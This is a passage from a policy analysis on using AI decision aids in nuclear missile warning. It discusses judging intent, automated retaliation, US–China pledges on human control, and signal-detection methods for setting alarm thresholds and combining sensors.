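### Judging intent

Working out what a launch means is much harder than detecting it. Agahi argues that AI may detect missiles well but lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a threat. In the 1995 Norwegian rocket case, the missing context was the launch notice, which never reached the radar crew.

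Software could help retrieve that kind of fact by matching a launch against notices of planned tests, known exercises and the usual activity at the launch site. Attribution, which means identifying who fired a missile and what type it is, also has a factual answer that analysts can check later. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, gives the example of an AI tool that could instantly identify the type of missile a warning crew is tracking.

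Software can use physics to forecast a missile's path, but the evidence that it can forecast what an enemy government intends to do is far weaker. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that little data from nuclear crises exists, and that each crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. A model trained on other crises could misread the signals. The Defense Innovation Unit nevertheless asks for software that can uncover "predictive threat behaviors" beyond what human analysts could find, and that phrase could mean either kind of forecast.

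People have no experience of nuclear attack either, and Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles was partly a guess. But a person can explain such a guess to a superior, who can dispute it. A machine may give its estimate of intent only as a score, without reasons, and a president with seven minutes to decide has little chance of finding out what produced it.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) that AI's most consequential effects may come from "shaping what commanders believe to be true", even if no machine has authority over weapons. A wrong estimate of intent would mislead commanders in this way, and it could also bias how officers interpret all later sensor data.

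### Recommending an action

An aid could go further and recommend actions, from starting bomber engines to choosing among strike options. For nuclear decisions, the only training data come from exercises and war games, whose outcomes reflect their designers' assumptions. A mistaken recommendation can lead directly to action, so the harm depends on whether people can undo that action. Starting engines by mistake wastes fuel and may alarm the other side, while a mistaken launch could kill millions of people.

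Theater missile defense is a better setting for automated recommendations because recent wars have produced records of real engagements and a person may have only seconds to choose. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes operators who must decide quickly where to use scarce, expensive interceptors such as the Patriot. Defense firms are already entering this market. Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI company Camgian in July 2026, and BAE has teamed up with Scale AI. Wasting an interceptor is costly but usually tolerable. However, a system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile can kill the aircraft's crew. Messmer notes that Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 even with human operators involved.

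### Would faster analysis give leaders more time?

Supporters of AI in early warning usually argue that faster analysis would leave leaders more time to think. Messmer makes this case and adds that leaders could use the time to de-escalate. In Blair's schedule, the warning teams take three minutes to make their first report, and the president has seven minutes to deliberate. If software cut those three minutes to a few seconds, and every later step happened correspondingly earlier, the president would have nearly ten minutes.

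The extra minutes would come at the beginning, though, when the president has only satellite data. They help only if the president uses them to wait for radar data.

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, doubts that AI would save much time. He argues that the American system already processes warning data quickly, so AI might bring only incremental improvements. The alert of June 3, 1980, supports his argument, because procedure prolonged it and faster data fusion would not have prevented that.

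Higgins (2025) is more cautious, arguing in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that AI should support the decision without speeding it up, because governments could react to faster analysis by automating more and expecting quicker responses. His concern has a precedent, since the extra warning time from the infrared satellites of the 1970s also made launch on warning more practical.

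A designer cannot control how a government uses the time that software saves, but procedures can reserve it for checking. For example, a rule could require crews to spend those minutes examining the separate sensor readings, and could forbid moving the president's decision earlier. Higgins also recommends that officials always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources, and that the warning system keep working if the AI fails. Both would help against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

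### An aid that looks for evidence of a false alarm

Most warning technology looks for signs of an attack, but Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alert is false. It would learn from past false alerts and failures of early warning systems. During a crisis, it could give officials an innocent explanation when fear and procedure both push them toward believing the alarm.

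Sankaran's main argument is that, historically, people such as Petrov prevented disaster by relying on instinct to suggest other explanations for what their systems reported. He also quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who worried that the warning system reduces a leader's role to endorsing what the sensors report. An aid that gathered evidence that the alarm might be false would give the leader something to weigh against it.

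The past cases suggest what such an aid could check:

- **Test data (1979):** whether anyone is running a simulation, and whether the sensors themselves have detected anything.
- **Corrupted messages (1980):** whether different command posts are receiving the same numbers.
- **Sunlight (1983):** whether the sun, the clouds and the satellite line up in a way that could produce a false reading.
- **Research rockets (1995):** whether another country has announced a launch from that place and time.

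Most of these checks involve looking up a fact or calculating an angle, so they need little training data. This is an advantage because there are too few serious false alarms to train a reliable model, and they differ so much that a model trained on them might recognize only the old ones. The thousands of routine false tracks could help a model recognize sensor noise, but they would have helped it little in recognizing a test tape or a bad chip.

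An aid that always looks for innocent explanations will sometimes find one during a real attack. At Pearl Harbor, Lieutenant Tyler took the radar echo for an expected flight of B-17s, and software with access to the flight schedule might have offered the same explanation. An enemy could also exploit the aid by announcing a test launch and then attacking under cover of it. The aid should therefore report when its search finds nothing, and state what evidence would rule out each explanation it offers. At Pearl Harbor, it would have prompted Tyler to check whether the echo was far too large for the B-17s. With those safeguards, Sankaran's idea is one of the better uses of AI in warning, because it adds a check that crews under pressure may skip and leaves the sensor evidence in place.

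### Automated retaliation

Some strategists want to give machines far more authority. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier weapons were leaving presidents so little time to decide that an attack might kill leaders or cut them off before they could respond. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear response, using decisions the president had made in advance.

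Deterrence provides some support for this proposal. An enemy that believed it could kill the president before any order went out might be tempted to try, and guaranteed retaliation would remove that temptation. It could also ease the pressure to launch early, since a president who knew that retaliation would follow in any case could wait to see whether the warning was real. Former Soviet officers have defended their own system, Perimeter, on similar grounds. By most accounts, a senior official had to activate Perimeter during a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the leadership, and officers in a bunker still had to carry out the launch.

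The risk of a mistaken launch depends heavily on what triggers the system. A system that waits for nuclear explosions is largely protected from false missile warnings, because a faulty chip or a patch of sunlight cannot produce the destruction of a city on the ground. But if weapons must leave before the attack lands, the machine has to act on warning alone, without the human doubt that ended past alarms. Every kind of false alarm described above could then start a war. Sankaran quotes Fred Iklé, a senior American defense official during the Cold War, who said that anyone promising "a totally reliable and safe launch on warning posture" was a fool.

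The United States also has other ways to make retaliation likely. Submarines at sea can survive a first strike, and a legal line of succession passes the president's authority to someone else. Both depend on communications that an attack might destroy, but strengthening those communications would address the same fear without giving a machine the decision. Shanahan, who was still running the Pentagon's AI center in 2019, publicly rejected the proposal soon after it appeared.

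### What governments have promised

Governments have said that a machine will not decide to use nuclear weapons. In October 2024 the Biden administration barred the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The next month Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* describes this as a clear red line, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that it was not a formal agreement.

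Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it extends beyond nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

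Neither statement limits what software may do before the president sees its assessment of a warning, or requires that anyone check that assessment. Suppose that software fuses the sensor data, judges that an attack is under way and shows the president a confidence score of 98 percent. If the president then orders a nuclear strike, a human has controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the 2024 statement requires, and has been involved in a major military action, as Bessent described.

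At a 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action" on military AI (GZERO Media, *China's nuclear noncommitment*). China attended but did not sign. The blueprint calls for human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, and a missile warning informs such a decision. But a crew that glanced at an AI assessment and passed it on could claim to have been involved.

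Perry World House (2026), a global policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch weapons on their own, but have not formally committed even to that. Commitments about warning systems would be harder to write, because governments keep the details of their sensors and software secret. The institute notes that much military AI has commercial origins and that some of the standards and testing practices for that technology are already public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement without revealing how their warning systems work.

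## Setting the threshold for an alarm

A decision aid scores each event in its sensor data by how closely it resembles an attack, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is too low, crews spend their time on false alarms caused by sunlight and falling rocket bodies, but if it is too high, the aid may miss an attack. Signal detection theory, developed for radar in the Second World War, provides a method for choosing the threshold. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) applies this method to selecting airline passengers for quicker screening, and the same mathematics works for missiles.

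### The rule, step by step

Suppose the aid has just taken a reading of one event. Before the reading, the probability that the event was an attack was the base rate, p. The reading changes that probability by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if there is an attack than if there is none. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives the result as odds, meaning the probability of attack divided by the probability of no attack:

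odds of attack after the reading = likelihood ratio × p / (1 − p)

Leaving aside the option of withholding a judgment, the aid must now raise an alarm or stay quiet. Staying quiet does harm only if there is an attack, so its expected cost is the probability of attack times the cost of a miss. An alarm does harm only if there is no attack, so its expected cost is the probability of no attack times the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which is the case when:

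odds of attack after the reading > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

Combining the two lines gives the threshold:

**likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)**

If one event in 100 is an attack and a missed attack is as harmful as a false alarm, the aid should raise an alarm only for readings at least 99 times as probable in an attack as otherwise. If a miss is ten times as harmful, a ratio of 9.9 is enough. The same rule can be stated as a minimum posterior probability, which is the probability of attack given the reading. The aid should raise an alarm when that probability passes 50 percent if the two errors are equally harmful, or about 0.1 percent if a miss is 1,000 times as harmful.

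*Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives the full version of the formula, in which the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to miss a case than to catch it. The paper's examples are medical. If a disease has no effective treatment, failing to diagnose it does the patient very little additional harm, however terrible the disease is.

Likewise, the harm from missing a nuclear attack is only the damage that an alarm would have prevented, which is much less than the total damage of the attack. An alarm may let bombers escape and leaders take shelter. It may also let a president fire the silo missiles before they are lost, but firing them would not stop the warheads already on their way. The prospect of the country's destruction therefore does not justify accepting almost any number of false alarms, because it includes losses that no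 alarm could prevent.

### Sensitivity and the ROC curve

A threshold can separate attacks from harmless events more reliably when their readings are farther apart. The usual measure of this separation is d' (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two average readings in standard deviations. The simplest version assumes that both sets of readings follow bell curves of the same width. If d' is zero, the curves coincide and the readings can't distinguish attacks from harmless events.

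Kaivanto and Steel give the example of a test with a d' of 2. With a very low threshold, it catches 99 percent of real cases but also flags 69 percent of healthy people. A threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores gives 84 percent and 16 percent, and a strict one gives 31 percent and 1 percent. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the test along this curve, so one kind of error falls as the other rises. The designer needs better evidence to reduce both, because better evidence raises d' and lifts the whole curve.

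Most familiar tests have a low d'. Scurich and colleagues list values of about 1 for tornado forecasts, 2 for the standard blood test for prostate cancer, and 1.5 to 2.7 for polygraphs, and note that researchers rarely report values of 3 or more. There seems to be no public figure for missile-warning systems. Their d' is probably higher, because a rocket plume is a much clearer signal than the pulse changes a polygraph records, so the examples below use values of 5 or more.

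### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if its target is rare enough. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) explains this to Pentagon program managers with an imaginary cargo scanner. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The scanner flags 90 of those and only 5 percent of the 10,000 harmless items, which its developers would consider a good result. But that 5 percent is 500 items, so only 90 of the 590 alarms, or about 15 percent, are real. The scanner's users notice this low percentage, while its developers focus on the 90 percent of threats it catches.

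Nuclear attacks are far rarer than the bombs in that example. Suppose a warning system examines 1,500 events a year, close to the number of routine display conferences in 1979, and the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. If an attack would appear as one event, the base rate is about 6.7 in 10 million. Now suppose an aid catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm for only 0.01 percent of harmless events. An alarm is then 9,900 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless event. Multiplying the base rate by 9,900 gives a posterior probability of about 0.7 percent. Only about one alarm in 150 would be real, even though the aid would give a false alarm only once every six or seven years.

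An alarm is much more likely to be real during a crisis. If the base rate rises a thousandfold, to one event in 1,500, the same alarm from the same aid means an 87 percent chance of attack. At about four events a day, that base rate amounts to a 4 percent chance of attack over 13 days, the usual length given for the Cuban missile crisis. Many people would consider 4 percent a low estimate for that crisis, so a thousandfold rise is not as extreme as it sounds.

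The best threshold also depends on the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel compare tuberculosis testing in the United States, where they put the prevalence at 0.05 percent, with testing in Lusaka, Zambia, where it was 0.87 percent. They assume the same costs and the same weak test, with a d' of 1. In the United States, the best threshold flags 1.6 percent of healthy people and catches 14 percent of the sick. In Lusaka, it flags 78 percent of healthy people and catches 96 percent of the sick.

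### The price of caution

An aid that follows the rule can miss most attacks. The table shows the best threshold under four judgments of how bad misses and false alarms are. It assumes the same base rate of 6.7 in 10 million and a detector with a d' of 5, far better than any of the tests that Scurich and colleagues list.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Probability of attack needed for an alarm | Attacks caught | False alarms at 1,500 events a year |
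|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times smaller | 99.9% | 4% | Practically none |
| Equal | 50% | 37% | One in about 15,000 years |
| 1,000 times greater | 0.1% | 85% | One in about 18 years |
| 1 million times greater | 0.0001% | 99% | About seven a year |

If a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, the aid misses nearly two attacks out of three. Attacks are so rare that it sounds an alarm only for readings stronger than the average attack produces. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the aid catches 85 percent of attacks and gives about four false alarms per 100,000 events, but only about one alarm in 65 would be real.

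Better evidence greatly improves detection. If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, raising d' from 5 to 6 doubles the share of attacks caught, from 37 to 74 percent, and makes false alarms slightly rarer. With a d' of 3, the best threshold would catch only about six attacks in 10,000, so the aid would be almost useless.

A buyer could easily overlook all this because developers often summarize a detector by the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event. Random guessing scores 0.5, a perfect detector scores 1, and the detector in the table scores 0.9998. But that figure averages over every threshold, while a warning system for rare attacks uses only the left edge of the curve, where the false alarm rate is near zero.

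The long intervals between false alarms in the table are not reassuring either, because they come from the far tails of a bell curve and cover only sensor noise. A failing chip or a simulated attack on a live display can also look like a real attack, and getting better at distinguishing rocket plumes from glare makes neither less likely.

### A threshold for each action

A false alarm does harm only through the action it triggers. These actions range from a telephone call to a nuclear strike, so no single threshold can suit them all.

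Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, build this into a model for intelligence analysts. Each type of alert corresponds to a response that the government has already planned, with its own cost and lead time (the notice it needs to work). An alert that comes too late for its response counts as a miss. At every step, the analyst compares the expected cost of each alert with that of waiting for more information.

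The least disruptive response to a warning is to check it again, by calling the other command posts or looking at the raw sensor data. A threshold that produced seven false alarms a year would be tolerable for such checks. Starting bomber engines is more disruptive, but it can be reversed and makes sense even when the probability of attack is small.

A nuclear launch is at the other end. A mistaken launch could start the war the warning system is meant to help prevent, while a president who holds back during a real attack would lose some silo missiles but still have the submarines. If a mistaken launch is 1,000 times worse than failing to launch in time, the first row of the table applies, and the president should be 99.9 percent certain of an attack before launching. A single detector with a d' of 5 would provide that certainty in only one of every 25 attacks. People who think the silo missiles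 are essential to deterrence would choose a lower ratio, but it would have to be far lower before ordinary warning data could justify a launch.

Standley, Nuño and Sharpe of the US National Defense University reach a similar result by a different method in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*. They apply the likelihood-ratio test to attack warning, using deaths in past wars as the measure of harm. They favor keeping bombers on alert to take off on warning, because commanders can recall them. They conclude that no detection system could achieve a false-alarm rate low enough for launch on warning with unlimited retaliation.

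They make one exception, which is much less convincing. They would consider it rational to act on a warning at a likelihood ratio of only about six if satellites could confirm that only ten missiles were coming and that each could kill at most a million people. This depends on a base rate of 8.8 percent, their estimate of the yearly chance that NATO will be attacked in a war of any size. But a warning system examines many events a year. If it examines 1,500, the base rate per event is about 6 in 100,000, and a likelihood ratio of six would raise the probability of an attack to less than 1 in 2,000. Their comparison also assumes that acting would prevent the deaths from the attack, which retaliation cannot do.

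### "Assured" warning in a theater

Theater commanders have chosen a much lower threshold than the one for strategic warning. Their policy of "assured" warning accepts more false reports to gain speed, whereas Strategic Command's 2011 instruction leaves "little room for error" in strategic warning. Hayes sees the difference as a deliberate choice to save forces in theater and to preserve nuclear stability at the strategic level.

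The formula supports the theater policy in every respect. In a regional war the base rate is high, because missiles may arrive daily. A false alarm usually does little harm, since most people who receive one only have to take cover. The warning message gives the estimated time to impact and the area at risk, so people elsewhere can carry on. Missiles are in flight for only a few minutes, so a late report counts as a miss.

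Suppose that one event in ten is a real threat and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The required likelihood ratio is then 0.09, so the aid should sound the alarm even when a reading is somewhat more typical of a harmless event. If there is time for only a rough reading, with a d' of 3, the best threshold still catches 99 percent of attacks but sets off false alarms for about a quarter of harmless events. The same rough reading would be useless for strategic warning if misses and false alarms were equally bad, because the aid would catch only six attacks in 10,000.

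Crews can also limit the harm from a false theater warning by correcting it quickly. Under the instruction, a crew that has released a false report must immediately send a cancellation and announce it on the conference call. If a system fault keeps producing false data, the crew can shut off outgoing messages until someone fixes it.

When false alarms are frequent, people stop listening to them. Cazares recounts press reports about an American warship off Bahrain in 1987. Someone had turned off the audible alarm on its radar-warning system because the frequent beeps annoyed him, and the operator was looking away when the display flashed a warning of an Iraqi jet. The attack killed 37 sailors. A designer who counts only the minutes people spend in shelters as the harm of false alarms will set the threshold too low.

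A low theater threshold can also cause problems at the strategic level, because the theater and strategic networks share equipment. The instruction lists "mistyping", such as putting a theater missile in the wrong warning category, among the errors crews must avoid, since the category determines what other commands do next. Hayes worries that a centralized system could now pass a regional error upward within seconds and amplify it. An aid that serves both networks should mark each report with the standard it met, because a report good enough to send soldiers to a shelter is weak evidence for a president to act on.

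### Nobody knows the base rate

One can object that the formula's most important number is a guess. *What Are the Odds* (2013), an article in the Nonproliferation Review, calls classical statistics "woefully inadequate" for estimating the risk of nuclear war from so little data. It instead uses Bayesian methods, which start from a stated degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of the American warning system, also treats probability as a degree of belief, but warns that with so little evidence the figures "may be fuzzy".

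The available estimates are rough. Standley and colleagues base theirs on wars between states since 1816. About 2 percent of the attacks in their data killed between one and ten million people in the defending state. Multiplying that share by their 8.8 percent annual chance of an attack on NATO gives roughly one chance in 500 a year of an attack on that scale. However, nearly all of the wars in their data were fought without nuclear weapons.

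*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the chance that the United States or Russia will launch because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. A mistaken Russian launch would still be a real attack on the United States, so it counts toward the base rate of attacks. The paper's median estimate is 0.9 percent a year, but the 90 percent range runs from 0.02 to 7 percent, a factor of 350.

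A designer can run the calculation over a range of base rates. The next table shows the results for the earlier alarm, which has a 99 percent hit rate and a 0.01 percent false alarm rate.

| Yearly chance of attack in calm times | Probability of attack after an alarm, calm | Same alarm, base rate 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 98.5% |

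In calm times, even people whose estimates of the yearly risk of attack differ by a factor of 100 should agree that this alarm is probably false, that nobody should launch on it, and that it justifies a second look. In a crisis, answers range from probably false to almost certainly real, and the aid should show that range. Showing only a single figure of 87 percent would hide how much of the answer came from an assumption.

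Averaging the range may also give a higher risk than people expect. If a planner thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 200, close to the higher figure. The rule uses that average because it minimizes expected cost. A small chance that attacks are fairly likely therefore affects the average more than a large chance that they are extremely unlikely.

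A fixed threshold implies assumptions about the risk of attack and the harm of each kind of error, even if its designer refuses to estimate the base rate. Scurich and colleagues point out that a designer can avoid weighing misses against false alarms by fixing one error rate in advance. For example, a government might decide to tolerate one false alarm every ten years. With 1,500 events a year and a d' of 5, the resulting threshold catches 88 percent of attacks. But if the yearly risk of attack is 1 in 1,000, that threshold is best only for someone who thinks a miss is about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a crisis multiplies the base rate by 1,000 and nobody moves the threshold, it is best for someone who thinks a miss is only twice as bad.

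### What a crisis does to the calculation

A crisis makes an attack more likely, and it also makes people more inclined to believe that one is happening. These two effects are hard to separate during the crisis, when telling them apart matters most.

According to Blair, as quoted in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (2013), NORAD once gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence already counted as one of the two, so a positive sign from a single sensor was enough. Blair also says NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

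Requiring less evidence when the base rate of attack rises is correct in principle. But NORAD's rule gave a week of high tension the same weight as a radar track, without any estimate of how strongly either indicated an attack. Its treatment of outages was worse, because sensors also fail for ordinary reasons during a crisis. An outage is therefore only slightly more probable during an attack than at other times, unless something else suggests sabotage.

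In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) calculated from NORAD's data that, if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strike would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. In the 2013 model by Barrett and his coauthors, crises take up less than 0.2 percent of the time but account for roughly half of the average risk of accidental war. Both results depend on decades-old counts of false alarms and on assumptions about how leaders would behave. *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a later RAND paper by Barrett, describes the usual assumption that leaders in a crisis may be "more psychologically or strategically predisposed" to launch.

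An aid can make this worse by leading an officer to count the crisis twice. Suppose its software has already raised the base rate a thousandfold because of the crisis, and it reports an 87 percent probability of attack. An officer who assumes that figure reflects only sensor data, and multiplies the odds by another thousand to account for the crisis, will end up more than 99.9 percent sure.

To prevent this, the aid should show the likelihood ratio separately from the base rate. The display could show that the reading is 9,900 times as likely during an attack as without one, alongside the resulting probability of an attack for a low, a middle and a high base rate. Intelligence officials could set those three rates before anyone had seen the reading. Officers could then debate the political situation separately from the reliability of the sensors.

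A plain alarm also omits information that the likelihood ratio provides. In the example where a miss is considered 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the same siren would sound for a reading that barely crosses the threshold and for one typical of a real attack. In calm times, the first implies a 0.1 percent chance of attack and the second 15 percent. Only experiments could show whether officers with three minutes to report could properly use a display of the likelihood ratio.

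A crisis can also make a false alarm more harmful, at least when it triggers a visible measure such as a bomber takeoff, which could set off an alarm on the other side. This partly offsets the case for a lower threshold for such measures, and a designer who adjusts only the base rate will make the aid too quick to trigger them.

War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that the American military presumes war would build up slowly, and that this has produced complacent training and a "lasting disdain for the surprise first strike". An aid that assumes a very low base rate of attack in peacetime could build the same presumption into software, and an enemy who knew this would have a reason to attack on a quiet day. This is a good argument for keeping the assumed base rate well above zero in calm times, and for letting protective steps begin on weak evidence if they would do little harm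 in a false alarm. It does not support launching on weak evidence, because false alarms also happen on quiet days.

### Who decides what an error costs

The cost ratio is a moral and political judgment that data cannot settle. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether technical experts should make such judgments. Kaivanto and Steel trace the debate to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept a hypothesis, because how sure they need to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves.

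Jeffrey's division of labor suits nuclear warning well. Software engineers have no authority to decide how many false alarms are worth one missed attack, and an aid that reports the strength of the evidence leaves that decision to people who have the authority. But the aid still needs a threshold, because no president can look at 1,500 events a year and the aid or its crew must discard most of them. Heather Douglas has argued more recently that value judgments enter even earlier, when someone decides how to classify a doubtful piece of data. In a warning system, that includes the choice to label a faint track as noise.

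Blum and Paté-Cornell have the analyst use the preferences of the official who will receive the warning, because analysts "are not supposed to express their own preferences". A government could do the same for software. For each action, the president or defense secretary would decide in advance how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and engineers would turn that ratio into a threshold. But leaders may never have thought about the ratio, or may give one answer in a briefing and another in a crisis. Most people find it easier to reject a specific number than to invent one, so engineers can help by working backward from a false alarm rate, as in the example of one every ten years, and asking whether the official really believes that a miss is 2,000 times worse.

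The ratio also depends on whose losses are counted. Standley and colleagues measure the harm of inaction in combat deaths among NATO countries. A mistaken strike would kill civilians in Russia and lead to deaths in neutral countries, among people who have no say in the decision. Someone who counted those deaths too would consider a false alarm much more harmful and demand stronger evidence before a launch.

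Outsiders will have trouble checking the choice of threshold because a government has a good reason to keep it secret. An enemy who knew the threshold could try to design an attack that stayed below it. Scurich and colleagues describe how American airport security handles a similar problem by making its selection of passengers partly random, so that none can count on quick screening. Random alarms would be a poor idea in a nuclear command post, but a government could keep the thresholds secret and still show the cost ratios to a legislature's oversight committee. This would at least give someone outside the military a chance to object.

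## Combining sensors and guarding against shared failures

The calculations so far treated each event as a single reading from one detector. A warning system has several kinds of sensor, and requiring two to agree can cut false alarms far more than improving either one. But the sensors must fail for different reasons, which is hard to arrange and harder to verify. A common-cause failure, in which one fault causes several apparently separate sources to be wrong at once, can cancel most of the gain.

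### What a second sensor can confirm

According to Marsh, dual phenomenology, the pairing of infrared satellites with radar, has the narrow purpose of keeping crews from mistaking a natural phenomenon for a launch. Radar shows no track when a satellite picks up sunlight on a cloud, and satellites detect no rocket plume when radar picks up the moon. In the system Marsh studied in 1985, NORAD's commander could report high confidence only if more than one family of sensors had detected the launch. Saltini and colleagues describe a similar rule today, that an alert requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems.

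Agreement between satellite and radar is strong evidence that a missile is in flight, and the radar track helps show where it is going. Neither sensor can show why someone fired it or what it carries. Requiring both to agree would not have ruled out the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, since it was a real rocket. A third kind of sensor, which detects nuclear explosions from satellites, could confirm a nuclear attack, but only after the first warhead had exploded.

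Marsh estimated that the second detection would come three to seven minutes after the system had evaluated the first. For a submarine-launched missile with a flight time of about 12 minutes, the slowest case left two and a half minutes before impact and no time for a presidential decision.

A second sensor is also not always available. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, as quoted by Hayes, rates a type of sensor "green" if it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat could come. If infrared and radar each cover exactly 75 percent of the same area and their gaps don't overlap, both cover only half of it. A decision aid should therefore check whether two kinds of sensor cover the launch point instead of relying on the overall rating.

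In stereo coverage, two satellites observe the same plume from different angles, so a computer can work out its position in three dimensions. The 2011 instruction requires complete stereo coverage of a theater before crews may rate satellite coverage there as green. According to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), the new satellites the Pentagon is placing in low orbit will each produce a two-dimensional track, and a ground system will combine tracks from several satellites into a three-dimensional one.

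A second satellite with a different viewpoint can expose a defect in the first, or a reflection visible only from a certain angle. It would probably have exposed the false launches that Petrov saw in 1983. But both satellites detect heat, so a fire or a harmless space launch can appear to both, and stereo coverage is therefore better evidence of a heat source's location than of its cause.

### When evidence multiplies

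Suppose that a sensor detects 95 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm for one harmless event in 1,000. Its alarm is 950 times as probable during an attack as during a harmless event, so its likelihood ratio is 950. If a second sensor of the same quality also sounds, a decision aid should multiply the two ratios, for a combined ratio of 902,500, only if the sensors' errors are independent.

That is correct if the sensors' errors are independent given the true state. In other words, if there is an attack, a miss by one sensor must not make a miss by the other any more or less likely, and if there is no attack, the same must hold for false alarms. The alarms themselves will still tend to occur together, because both sensors respond to real missiles. The rule that always holds is:

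**likelihood ratio of both alarms = likelihood ratio of the first × likelihood ratio of the second, given the first**

If the sensors' errors are independent, both sound in 90.25 percent of attacks (0.95 × 0.95) and in one in a million harmless events (0.001 × 0.001).

If a shared fault also sets off both alarms once in every 100,000 harmless events, it adds ten false double alarms per million events, raising the total from about one to about 11. A false first alarm is then much more likely to be accompanied by a false second one, so the second alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 87 instead of 950.

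The table compares ways of using the two sensors. As in the earlier examples, there are 1,500 events a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each year.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks caught | False alarms per million harmless events | How often | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 95% | 1,000 | 1.5 a year | 0.06% |
| Either of two sensors | 99.75% | About 2,000 | 3 a year | 0.03% |
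| Both sensors, independent errors | 90.25% | 1 | Once in about 670 years | 38% |
| Both sensors, with the shared fault | 90.25% | 11 | Once in about 60 years | 5% |

Making each sensor's own false alarms ten times rarer would lower the combined rate only from 11 to 10 in a million, whereas halving the rate of the shared fault would lower it to 6 in a million. Adding a third sensor with the same fault would also leave the rate at about 10 in a million. A third sensor without the fault would lower it to 11 in a billion, but a rule requiring all three sensors to agree would catch only 86 percent of attacks.

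Assuming that a shared fault occurs once in 100,000 events is not pessimistic. At 1,500 events a year, that would be about one fault every 67 years, whereas NORAD's computers put false attacks on other command posts' displays at least three times in the seven months from November 1979 to June 1980. A harmless rocket whose early track points toward the country can also set off both sensors, even when both are working perfectly.

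Requiring alarms from both sensors nearly eliminates false alarms but misses about one attack in ten, while accepting an alarm from either sensor misses only one in 400. An alarm from either sensor is enough for reversible measures, but an irreversible step should require alarms from both at a minimum. The table shows that even when both sensors agree, a great deal of doubt remains on an ordinary day.

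Shared failures can also cause misses. If one attack in 100 cut off both sensors, the "either" rule would miss 1.25 percent of attacks instead of 0.25 percent. A designer therefore has to look for faults that cut off several sources as well as faults that set off false alarms in them.

### Where independence is lost

Two sensors can use different physics and still send their data through the same computer. According to Hayes, one control station in Colorado processed data from the infrared satellites for both strategic and theater warning in 2011. A backup site could run in parallel, which protects against a fire or a power cut, but not against a programming error if both sites run the same software.

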